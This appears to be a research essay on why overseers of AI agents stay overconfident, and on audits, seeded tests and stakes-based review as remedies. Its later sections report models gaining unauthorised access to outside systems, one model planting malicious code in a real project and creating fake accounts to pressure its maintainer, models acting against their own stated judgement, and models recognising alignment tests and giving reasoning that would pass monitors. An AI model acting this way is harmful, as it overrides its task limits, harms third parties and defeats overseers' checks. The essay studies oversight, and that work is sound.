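The developers overestimated the benefit by 43 percentage points before they started and by 39 after they finished. The true effect is uncertain, plausibly between 2% and 39% more time, but even a 2% increase is far from what they believed. The developers knew their own projects well and came closer than the outside experts, but they were still wrong about the direction of the effect.

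Experience taught the developers so little because none of them did the same task both with and without AI. Each completed about 15 tasks on average, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. A developer who finished a task in two hours with AI could not see that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. Years of programming did not provide this comparison, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition was not met, even though the developers were experts by any ordinary standard.

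The trial used AI tools from early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concludes that developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but that its data are weak evidence of how much.

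A belief that AI reduces completion time by 20% could therefore have been wrong in 2025 and right in 2026 without anybody learning anything. Similarly, an overseer who always expects an agent to succeed will become more accurate as agents improve, and may mistake this for growing skill. The developers' forecasts may still have contained some useful information. A separate analysis of data from METR's developer research estimated that AI reduced completion time by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit, compared with 6% overall.

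In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains, but a survey cannot show whether they gain more or are just more convinced that they do. METR looked for evidence to support the answers of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

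METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, reading about other people's errors had some of the effect of calibration feedback. But the staff may have corrected too far, or AI may have been less useful for their work, so it is unclear whether their lower estimates were more accurate.

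### Accuracy, calibration or only confidence

Accuracy is the easiest to check of the three things that expertise might improve, and it varies by subject. Weather forecasters predict rain well, while NLP researchers predicted the results of new NLP methods with about chance accuracy. Experts are well calibrated where they have had years of scored practice. The scientists in *SciPredict* had little practice with the exact questions, but could still tell which ones their knowledge covered.

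The AI researchers might have had the same ability. Neither the emergent misalignment survey nor the study by Wen and colleagues collected probabilities, so there is no evidence on whether AI researchers are overconfident about AI behaviour or know their limits. The developers' estimates show a large shared error but not how sure each developer was. A researcher could test this by giving AI researchers, programmers and skilled forecasters the same hundred or so cases of an agent at work and asking each person for probabilities. This would take little time compared with what companies already spend on supervising agents.

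Studies of people with less specialised knowledge give little reason to think that knowledge alone makes confidence more accurate. A study by He and colleagues found no benefit from frequent use of AI, though only in a secondary analysis with no preregistered hypothesis. AI researchers can be fooled too, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues were by their own displays.

Even if expertise in the task does not help an overseer predict an agent's actions, it can help them recognise a harmful one. A programmer who did not predict that an agent would try to delete the only copy of the test data may still recognise the danger when the agent requests approval. A forecaster who cannot read the command might give a well-calibrated 5% chance that the agent will do something harmful, then approve the deletion because it looks like routine cleanup.

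## Why oversight work gives little of the feedback that learning needs

Weather forecasters became well calibrated by making daily forecasts and learning the outcomes promptly, and calibration training deliberately creates similar conditions. It requires many scored forecasts (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used 200 questions a session), prompt outcomes, and a target that stays the same long enough for what people learn about it to remain useful. Ordinary oversight meets none of these requirements well. Overseers forecast an AI system's behaviour all day, but they have little reason to write the forecasts down, they never learn many of the outcomes, and developers may replace the system before anyone has learned how it behaves.

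Researchers have hardly studied how overseers' confidence develops on the job, so the argument that overseers learn poorly from their work rests mostly on arithmetic, economic models and experiments with other tasks. But recent tests of AI agents show directly how much behaviour can differ between models and situations.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes "kind" environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the judgement that preceded it, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. It illustrates a wicked environment with the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would fall ill. He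 was always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next, so the plentiful feedback he received could only make him more confident in a false theory.

Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases a person learns from with the cases the person later has to judge. They call the learning environment kind if the two sets differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their example is a manager who uses a test to select job applicants. The last column of the table extends their scheme to AI oversight.

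| Systematic difference | Hiring manager | Overseer of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Some outcomes are missing | Never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | Never learns what followed most approved actions |
| The mix of cases has changed | The strongest applicants have stopped applying | A new filter approves routine requests, so only unusual ones arrive |
| The person's treatment of a case affects its outcome | Gives new employees excellent mentors | Gives the agent extra instructions on some tasks |
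| The cue is unrelated to the outcome | Judges applicants by their looks | Judges a plan by how fluently the agent explains it |

Random failures alone do not make an environment wicked, because an overseer who sees every outcome can still learn how often failures happen. More experience may not help when the cases an overseer sees differ systematically from the ones they need to predict, because a larger sample can have the same gaps. Hogarth and colleagues add that people usually assume future cases will match past ones, and that even someone who knows outcomes are missing has no obvious way to correct for them.

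Some oversight work gives fairly good feedback. A developer who predicts that a coding agent will rerun the tests after deleting a folder finds out within seconds whether that was right, and could check hundreds of such predictions in a week. If the developer also predicts that no colleague will need the folder's contents next month, the answer will come slowly and may never reach the developer. Being right about the agent's next step could easily make the developer more confident in both kinds of prediction.

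### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an overseer is 99% sure that each of an agent's actions will be harmless, but only 95% of them are. Over 1,000 actions, the overseer expects 10 harmful ones, and there are about 50. Yet the chance of seeing no harmful action in 20 consecutive cases is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and it takes 59 cases for that chance to fall below 5%.

If the overseer's 99% figure were correct, a run of 20 clean cases would happen 82% of the time. That is only about 2.3 times as likely as at the true rate, so a clean run is weak evidence, and it favours the wrong belief.

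The same calculation gives the number of cases without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a given level. For a rate r, that number is the smallest n for which (1 − r)ⁿ is below 0.05, or roughly 3/r.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Working days at 10 careful reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |
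| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,996 |

These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the reviewer catches every failure. A reviewer who approves the same harmless command three hundred times learns little about a different command. Unless someone plants test cases with known answers, an overseer of a reliable agent may wait months for a single failure to learn from.

A score would hardly reveal the problem either. The overseer who says 99% and is right 95% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.0491. Saying 95% instead would improve the score by only 0.0016, even though the overseer estimates the risk of error at 1% when it is 5%.

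### Rare failures are easier to miss

Overseers also have to notice failures, and people miss things more often when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects, a task similar to searching X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers came to expect none and stopped searching sooner.

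Some of these misses were accidental responses. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff found that people corrected many of their misses when they could take back their last answer. In later experiments with harder searches, people still missed targets more often when targets were rare, even when they could correct themselves.

The experiments used pictures, so reviewers of commands may not miss the same 30% of rare dangers. If they did, a reviewer of 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, would notice 7 and conclude that the agent fails 0.7% of the time. The reviewer would also need 427 clean reviews, rather than 299, to rule out a failure rate of 1%. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, testers refused the command less often after many harmless prompts. This fits the low-prevalence effect, but fatigue could also explain it.

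An analysis by Bastani and Cachon, cited in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), suggests that companies may find it harder to use pay to keep overseers vigilant as AI becomes more reliable. In Qi and Wang's own mathematical model, people who overrate an AI put too little effort into each project, so a more capable AI can sometimes lead to worse results. Overseers who put less effort into checking also collect less evidence that they have overrated the AI.

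### Outcomes that overseers never see

Overseers mostly learn about the cases they check, and they tend to check the ones they doubt. The overseer described earlier escalated the 30 least certain of 100 forecasts, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones. On review, 18 of those 30 turn out to be right, so the overseer learns that their doubtful forecasts come true 60% of the time. The other 70 were not checked, so the overseer doesn't learn that only 62 of them, or 89%, came true. If they felt 97% sure of those 70, they could not discover that they were overconfident by about 8 points.

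The record looks even better if the overseer assumes a forecast was correct when they hear nothing about it. They would then count 88 correct forecasts instead of 80 and believe that every forecast they felt sure about had come true.

Overseers also get little feedback on the actions they refuse. A developer who stops an agent from deleting a folder usually does not learn whether the deletion would have done harm, so an unnecessary fear can last for years. Hogarth and colleagues describe the related "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad experience and never discover that it is usually fine. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they verify its decisions selectively and explore too little.

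Even when people look for failures, they can find them too late for the feedback to be useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set while gathering transcripts for METR. Until then, anyone who had predicted in January that the model would stay inside the test network would have seemed right.

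Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity. Many of those transcripts came from runs that could not have produced such an incident, so the numbers do not give a meaningful failure rate. But learning whether a serious failure has happened can take a search this large, which no overseer could do by reading.

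### Why overseers meet larger gaps than the average suggests

An overseer who knows how often an AI fails overall still needs to know which tasks it fails at. AI systems often do one task very well and fail at another that looks almost the same, a pattern called jagged intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this pattern mathematically by placing tasks along a line. The AI has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its expected error is largest in the middle of a wide gap.

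Gans compares the AI to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. An engineer would report an average span of 5 metres. But 20% of the distance across is on short spans and 80% is on long ones, so the average span a walker experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who could tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

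If the known points are scattered at random along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length, the effect is larger. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error within a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length, so users face an average squared error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. A benchmark that takes one question from each gap would also underestimate this error, because it weights narrow and wide gaps equally.

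Adding knowledge makes the gaps smaller but no more even, so failures become smaller on average but no easier to locate. With twice as many supports, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

Gans also calculates how fast an ideal learner could map an AI's reliability by always testing the kind of task they are least sure about. If reliability varies as abruptly as the answers do in the basic model, halving the guaranteed upper limit on the learner's uncertainty takes about 4 times as many tests when tasks differ in one respect, and about 32 times as many when they differ in four. Overseers learn from whatever work arrives, so they would probably learn more slowly. Cautious users get no feedback from tasks they never delegate, and may never notice that a new version of the AI can do them well.

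The doubling in this theoretical model depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. Developers probably train AI systems most thoroughly on common requests, so a typical user may encounter fewer wide gaps than the model implies. An overseer who receives only the unusual requests may encounter more.

### When an update replaces what overseers have learned

Real updates can make an AI worse at some tasks even when the new version is better overall, which Gans's model does not allow. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate AI can lower the combined accuracy of the person and the AI if it makes new errors where the user has learned to trust it.

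Suppose an AI fails on 20 tasks out of 100, all of them involving dates. Its user has learned to check dates and corrects every error. An update then reduces the failures to 10, but none of them involve dates. The AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the accuracy of the user and AI together falls from 100% to 90%, because the user still checks only dates.

Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here that share is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three real prediction tasks, and proposed penalising new errors during training. Their systems were simple classifiers, and a current agent can change in many more ways.

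New versions also now arrive quickly. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By October it had also tested Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, about one new version every two months. An overseer who scored five forecasts every working day would score about 215 per version. Even if none of those forecasts failed, that would be too few to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

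Models whose names differ only slightly can behave very differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report how eight models behaved in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges at AISI. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often a model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project. They also analysed the models' written reasoning to see why models sometimes held back.

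| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
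| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

An overseer who learned from GPT-5.6 Sol to predict no attack with 93% confidence would have been right about GPT-6 Astra only 68% of the time. Someone who learned to expect attacks from Mythos 5 would have raised false alarms about Mythos 5.1 almost every time.

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these challenges, but the reasons it gave were mostly practical, such as the difficulty of carrying out an attack. An overseer who saw only the outcomes could conclude that it respected the limits of its task, and then be surprised if it tried one once an attack became easier.

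### When good behaviour in tests misleads

The investigation followed a real incident in July 2026. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

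Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether such conduct can be predicted by asking the model what it thinks of the action. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They edited the summary that the model relied on for its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

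After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, so an overseer who relied on its answers would have predicted no attack and been wrong every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, Mythos 5 most of all, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The six included GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which had never or almost never attacked in the 100 challenges. The difference may be because the models in the replay took over a task in which an attack was already under way. Their good record in the challenges therefore did not carry over even to another test of the same behaviour.

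The models' reasoning can also corrupt the feedback. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human developers use such files too. A reviewer who accepts this kind of reasoning will record a harmful action as acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning justified it.

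Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also raised the possibility much more often that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 had raised it in only 2% of its runs in the 100 challenges. AISI therefore cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. If recognition explains some of it, the cases that overseers learn from would, in Hogarth and colleagues' terms, differ systematically from the cases they have to judge. More tests that the models recognise would make overseers more confident without removing that difference.

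Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed that real people were at risk, although the attacks still broke the rules of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replay comparison because they considered its awareness of the simulation too high to draw conclusions. All of their evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, so how often models behave this way in other work is unknown.

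## What oversight should assume when confidence is unreliable

Ordinary work teaches overseers slowly, but they still have to decide every day whether to let an AI system act. How sure they need to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a good outcome is worth B, a failure costs L, and stopping the system gains and loses nothing. If the system behaves well with probability p, letting it proceed has an expected value of

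pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when p is greater than L/(L + B).

If a failure does 50 times as much harm as a success does good, letting the system proceed is worthwhile only when the probability of success is above 50/51, or about 98%. An overseer who is 99% sure of success will let it proceed, expecting an average gain of 0.99B − 0.01 × 50B, or 0.49B per case, where B is the benefit of a success. If such forecasts come true only 90% of the time, the average result is 0.9B − 0.1 × 50B, a loss of 4.1B per case. The same overconfidence matters much less when failures do little harm.

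| Cost of a failure | Confidence needed to proceed | Expected by an overseer who says 99% | Result if 90% come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | +0.98B | +0.8B |
| 5B | 83% | +0.94B | +0.4B |
| 10B | 91% | +0.89B | −0.1B |
| 50B | 98% | +0.49B | −4.1B |

Overseers can often escalate a case instead of stopping it. Suppose a review costs 0.1B and catches every failure. Reviewing is then worth pB − 0.1B, so skipping the review makes sense only if the expected loss from failure, (1 − p)L, is less than 0.1B. When L is 50B, the chance of failure has to be below 0.2%. Even a perfectly calibrated overseer who is 99% sure should therefore ask for the review, which raises the expected gain from 0.49B to 0.89B. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 cases in a row without a failure.

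A company that doubts its overseers' confidence can try to estimate p better or use procedures that do not require an estimate.

### Correcting confidence from a track record

An overseer's past forecasts show how often they are right when they say 99%, and a company can read each new "99%" as that rate. This relabelling would make Overseer C's figures as good as Overseer B's. The evidence that relabelling works comes from forecasts of things other than AI behaviour.

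Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, corrected each person's judgements separately. They asked 400 online workers for the probability that a blood cell was of a cancerous type. Each block of 24 images included a few from a set of 60 reserved for measuring bias. The researchers fitted the linear in log-odds model to each person's answers on those images, then used it to correct that person's other answers. They say that removing these biases can improve both the combined labels and the AI models trained on them.

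If β is zero, this model gives an α of about 0.48 for the overseer who says 99% and is right 90% of the time. That overseer would have to say 99.97% before the corrected figure reached the 98% threshold. Few people can reliably tell 99% from 99.97%, and an ordinary record contains too few cases at that level to check the correction. When stakes are high, applying the correction therefore means escalating almost everything this overseer sees.

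A record can also show that people are underconfident. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored a large set of forecasts by intelligence analysts. The forecasts were usually right, and Mandel and Barnes explain in the magazine *Policy Options* that the small calibration errors were mostly due to underconfidence. They showed that an intelligence organisation could reduce these errors by remapping the forecasts.

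Correcting forecasts seems to work best when outcomes are known quickly. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* tested corrections based on past performance for 27 flu forecasters over nine seasons. The best method improved short-term forecasts for almost all the forecasters, but improved whole-season forecasts for only about three-quarters of them. This may be because short-term forecasts can be scored every week and seasonal ones only once a year. An overseer can likewise score a forecast of an agent's next step almost immediately, but may wait much longer to learn whether anyone misses a deleted folder. A new version of the agent can make the overseer's past record obsolete for both kinds of forecast.

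### Using the order of cases but not the numbers

A company could review the cases where overseers are least confident, whatever their absolute level of confidence. This approach doesn't require calibration, but it does depend on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Researchers often report discrimination as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

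Suppose an AI fails in 10% of cases and reviewers have time to check 20%. Checking cases at random would catch 20% of the failures. Checking the lowest-rated cases would catch about 30% if the AUROC is 0.6 and about 57% if it is 0.8, assuming that ratings for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judging language models' answers scored about 0.6.

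Reviewing a fixed share of cases also doesn't account for how dangerous the whole set is. If a new version of the AI fails in 30% of cases and reviewers still check only 20%, they miss at least a third of the failures, however good the ranking is. If a set has no failures, all the reviews are unnecessary.

### Signals trained on past outcomes

Companies can also rank cases without asking overseers how sure they feel. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) studied an accounting system run by their employer, Docyt. An AI model categorises financial transactions, and bookkeepers confirm or correct the result. In the six months to June 2026, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 reviews and confirmed the model's answer 71% of the time.

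The researchers trained a separate program on these logs to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm an answer. It used the model's confidence, how often bookkeepers had confirmed earlier answers for the same vendor, category and client, and how unusual the amount was. On clients it had not seen in training, the program had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the model's confidence alone. Recalibrating the model's confidence corrected its overall level but raised its AUROC only to 0.672.

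Sinha and Pandey then calculated what would have happened if only the 20% of transactions with the lowest predicted chance of confirmation had gone to bookkeepers. Bookkeepers had corrected 92.5% of these. But 29.1% of all corrections were among the transactions that the system would have confirmed automatically. These percentages imply the following results for every 1,000 transactions.

| | Sent to a bookkeeper | Confirmed automatically |
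|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper had corrected the model | 185 | 76 |
| Bookkeeper had confirmed the model | 15 | 724 |

Bookkeepers would have wasted very little time, but about 9.5% of the automatic confirmations would have been wrong. By the threshold rule, confirming these transactions automatically is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is less than about 9.5 times the benefit of a correct entry. That error rate may be acceptable for categorizing a small expense, but not for an agent that could delete customer records.

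The advantage over ranking by the model's own confidence is also moderate, since that simpler method would have left 36.3% of the corrections unreviewed. A "correction" is any answer that a bookkeeper changed, and bookkeepers can be wrong. The researchers have designed a live experiment but have not yet run it.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before training

The accounting program predicts ordinary mistakes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict misbehaviour of the kind that surprised researchers in the emergent misalignment experiments. They used more than 5,000 questions, each naming a model, a set of training examples and a type of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on those examples would make the misbehaviour clearly more common. To find the true answers,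 they trained the models and tested them on multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option.

Leading AI models did little better than guessing when asked directly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 0.45. The researchers therefore divided the problem into four simpler questions:

- how often this type of misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs,
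- how coherently the examples push a model towards it,
- how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any type, and
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way.

An AI model judges the examples, and a simple statistical formula fitted to the results of earlier training runs combines the four answers into a probability. This "decomposed" forecaster had an AUROC of 0.80 on stronger models and training sets that were new to it. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.172 for always predicting the base rate of misbehaviour in the test cases, which was about 22%.

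The formula mostly improved calibration. When the researchers gave the same four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

An overseer could use these forecasts to decide whether to watch a new version of a model for sycophancy, but not to predict which reply will flatter the user. The tests covered only one method of training, with sets of 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples. This often reduced misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

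### Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed

The evidence on the reliability of an agent's own estimate is discouraging, though such an estimate would be easier to obtain. Kaddour and colleagues had agents based on three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent, based on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during or after each attempt. Estimates made after seeing the finished repair averaged 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (actual success rate 22%), 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (27%).

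Before the attempts, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. If each failure cost 50B, a company that accepted this figure would let the agent proceed and lose about 39B per repair.

The agents' doubts were little more useful than their confidence. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell more for repairs that succeeded (46 points) than for those that failed (38 points). A company that stopped the agent when its estimate dropped would have stopped successful repairs as well as failed ones.

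The researchers also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working repairs and 12 for broken ones, so the instruction lowered its confidence without making it better at telling them apart. Ordinary statistical recalibration corrected the level of confidence much better (a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30). When an agent can barely tell its successes from its failures, recalibration mostly moves every estimate towards the average success rate. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for broken repairs than for working ones, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

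These models are about a year old, and newer ones succeed more often, which by itself would reduce the overconfidence. Agents can also learn to estimate better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for confidence that matched the outcome of its attempts at text-based household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it still had difficulty telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such an estimate could help a company decide which tasks to give the agent, but would help less in deciding when to interrupt it.

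| Source of the estimate | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting model's own confidence | Whether a bookkeeper will confirm its answer | 0.66 |
| Program trained on review logs | Whether a bookkeeper will confirm the answer | 0.85 |
| Leading AI models, asked directly | Whether training will increase a misbehaviour | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Decomposed forecaster | Whether training will increase a misbehaviour | 0.80 |
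| Coding agents, before an attempt | Whether the repair will work | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| Coding agents, reviewing a finished repair | Whether the repair works | 0.51 to 0.58 |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so only figures for the same task are comparable. Both times the table includes a program fitted to recorded outcomes, the program did much better than a model asked directly. Such a program can learn from every case a company has scored, whereas an overseer learns only from their own. But someone has to record the outcomes, and failures that reviewers never noticed will be missing from the training data.

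### Combining several forecasts

If one overseer's confidence is unreliable, a company could ask several. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* found that a crowd's pooled forecasts were very well calibrated, with a reliability term of at most 0.0043 (zero is perfect). Pooling works because individual errors partly cancel, so it does little for errors that everyone makes.

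Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of an agent's failures. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of failures will get past all three. But if 8% of failures look harmless to everyone, and the overseers' other misses are independent, about 8% will get past all three, which is 80 times as many. Overseers of AI systems are likely to share blind spots like this, because projection leads them all to expect the agent to behave like a person.

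Adding AI forecasters may not help much. Moran and Whiting asked 20 language models which questions they could answer. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were difficult and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. A model's self-assessment matched another model's performance about as well as its own. In 87% of cases in the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

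When the agents had to look for bugs in finished repairs, the three models agreed in only 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those, so agreement was a poor reason to proceed. It seems safer to collect several forecasts and escalate any case that even one forecaster doubts. Forecasters are more likely to make different errors if they have different information, such as when one sees the agent's plan and another sees only the files the agent would change.

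### Rules based on stakes and reversibility

Some rules require a review whenever an action could do serious harm, however sure anyone feels. They rely on L often being easier to estimate than p. A developer may not know how often an agent misjudges what is in a folder, but can see that deleting a customer database would be far worse than deleting a temporary file.

Making an action reversible lowers L and therefore the confidence needed. Suppose L is 50B if a folder is lost for good, but only 0.5B if it can be restored from a backup. The backup then lowers the threshold from 98% to 33%. An overseer who says 99% and is right 90% of the time is still overconfident, but now gains an average of 0.85B per case, minus the resources used for the backup, instead of losing 4.1B.

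The argument for these rules rests on this arithmetic, not on experiments comparing them with overseers' judgement. Someone also has to decide which actions are serious, and they can get it wrong. A rule that treats build files as disposable will let an agent delete a build folder containing the only copy of the test data. An agent can also do serious damage through many small steps, so limits on spending or deletion should cover totals as well as single actions.

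Escalation also helps only if reviewers stay alert, and Anthropic's testers became less alert after many harmless prompts. A rule that escalates hundreds of routine actions could therefore make reviewers less careful with the few actions that matter.

### Random audits

A random audit, unlike a ranking, can estimate how many failures remain among the cases that would otherwise go unchecked, because each of those cases has a known chance of selection, whether or not it looks suspicious. The audited cases differ from the unaudited ones only by chance, so they provide what Hogarth and colleagues call a "kind" learning environment.

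In the accounting example, a company that audited a random 5% of its automatic confirmations would do 40 extra reviews per 1,000 transactions and find about four errors. After 10,000 transactions, it would have audited 400 and could estimate the error rate at about 9.5%, give or take 3 percentage points. Without the audit, the company would see only the transactions sent to bookkeepers and could not tell whether the program that chose them was getting worse.

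A company could audit risky actions more often than routine ones and still estimate the total number of failures. For example, if it audited one in two risky actions and one in 20 routine ones, it would count each failure found among the risky actions as two and each failure found among the routine actions as 20.

Audits done afterwards cannot prevent the failures they find, so they do not replace a check before an irreversible action. They also provide little information about very rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 actions, an audit of 400 actions will probably miss it. Auditors can also overlook failures in the actions they review, and the audit doesn't show how many.

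### Seeded test cases

A company can measure what reviewers miss by planting cases whose answers it already knows. In airport baggage screening, software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags, then shows screeners whether they noticed them. Anthropic's planted command was a similar test. It revealed how few testers would refuse a dangerous command, which the usual record of approvals would not have shown.

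Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted failures, or 70%, and also find 7 real ones. If real failures are as easy to notice as planted ones, there were probably about 10 real failures in total. Planted cases also give overseers quick, scored feedback, which they seldom get from ordinary work. If overseers state their confidence in each case, the company can use the planted cases to correct their confidence in the rest, as Epping and colleagues did with judgments about blood cells.

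Seeding may also counter the low-prevalence effect. If one action in 100 is harmful, adding ten harmful ones to every 100 raises the rate to one in ten. The same increase roughly halved the share of tools that people missed in the picture searches. It is unknown whether reviewers of an agent's commands would improve as much.

The method depends on the quality of the planted cases. Reviewers who learn to recognise planted cases will do well on the test without getting better at catching real failures. A company can also only plant failures it has thought of. In 2024, for example, nobody would have known to plant an example of a model that praised Nazis after learning to write insecure code.

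### Whether fixed rules waste good judgement

Experienced overseers could object that these rules don't account for what they know. Someone who has supervised an agent for months may be right that a particular deletion is safe. A compulsory review then wastes time, and the overseer is treated like a beginner.

The waste is usually small compared with the loss that the rule prevents. In the original example, an unnecessary review would waste 0.1B. Skipping the review when the overseer says 99% but is right 90% of the time turns a gain of 0.8B into a loss of 4.1B. The rule would therefore be worthwhile even if only one in 25 overseers were this overconfident and the rest never needed it. The objection is much stronger for low-stakes, reversible actions. If a failure loses only B, the same review is not worthwhile once the chance of good behaviour is above 90%.

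Overseers also know things that no automatic system can observe. For example, a developer may remember that a colleague put test data in the build folder that morning. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that decide whether a person or an AI should handle each case. It proves that such a system has to identify where each one is better, which becomes impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. It also shows that common ways of combining a person's answer with an AI's probabilities do not preserve the person's calibration.

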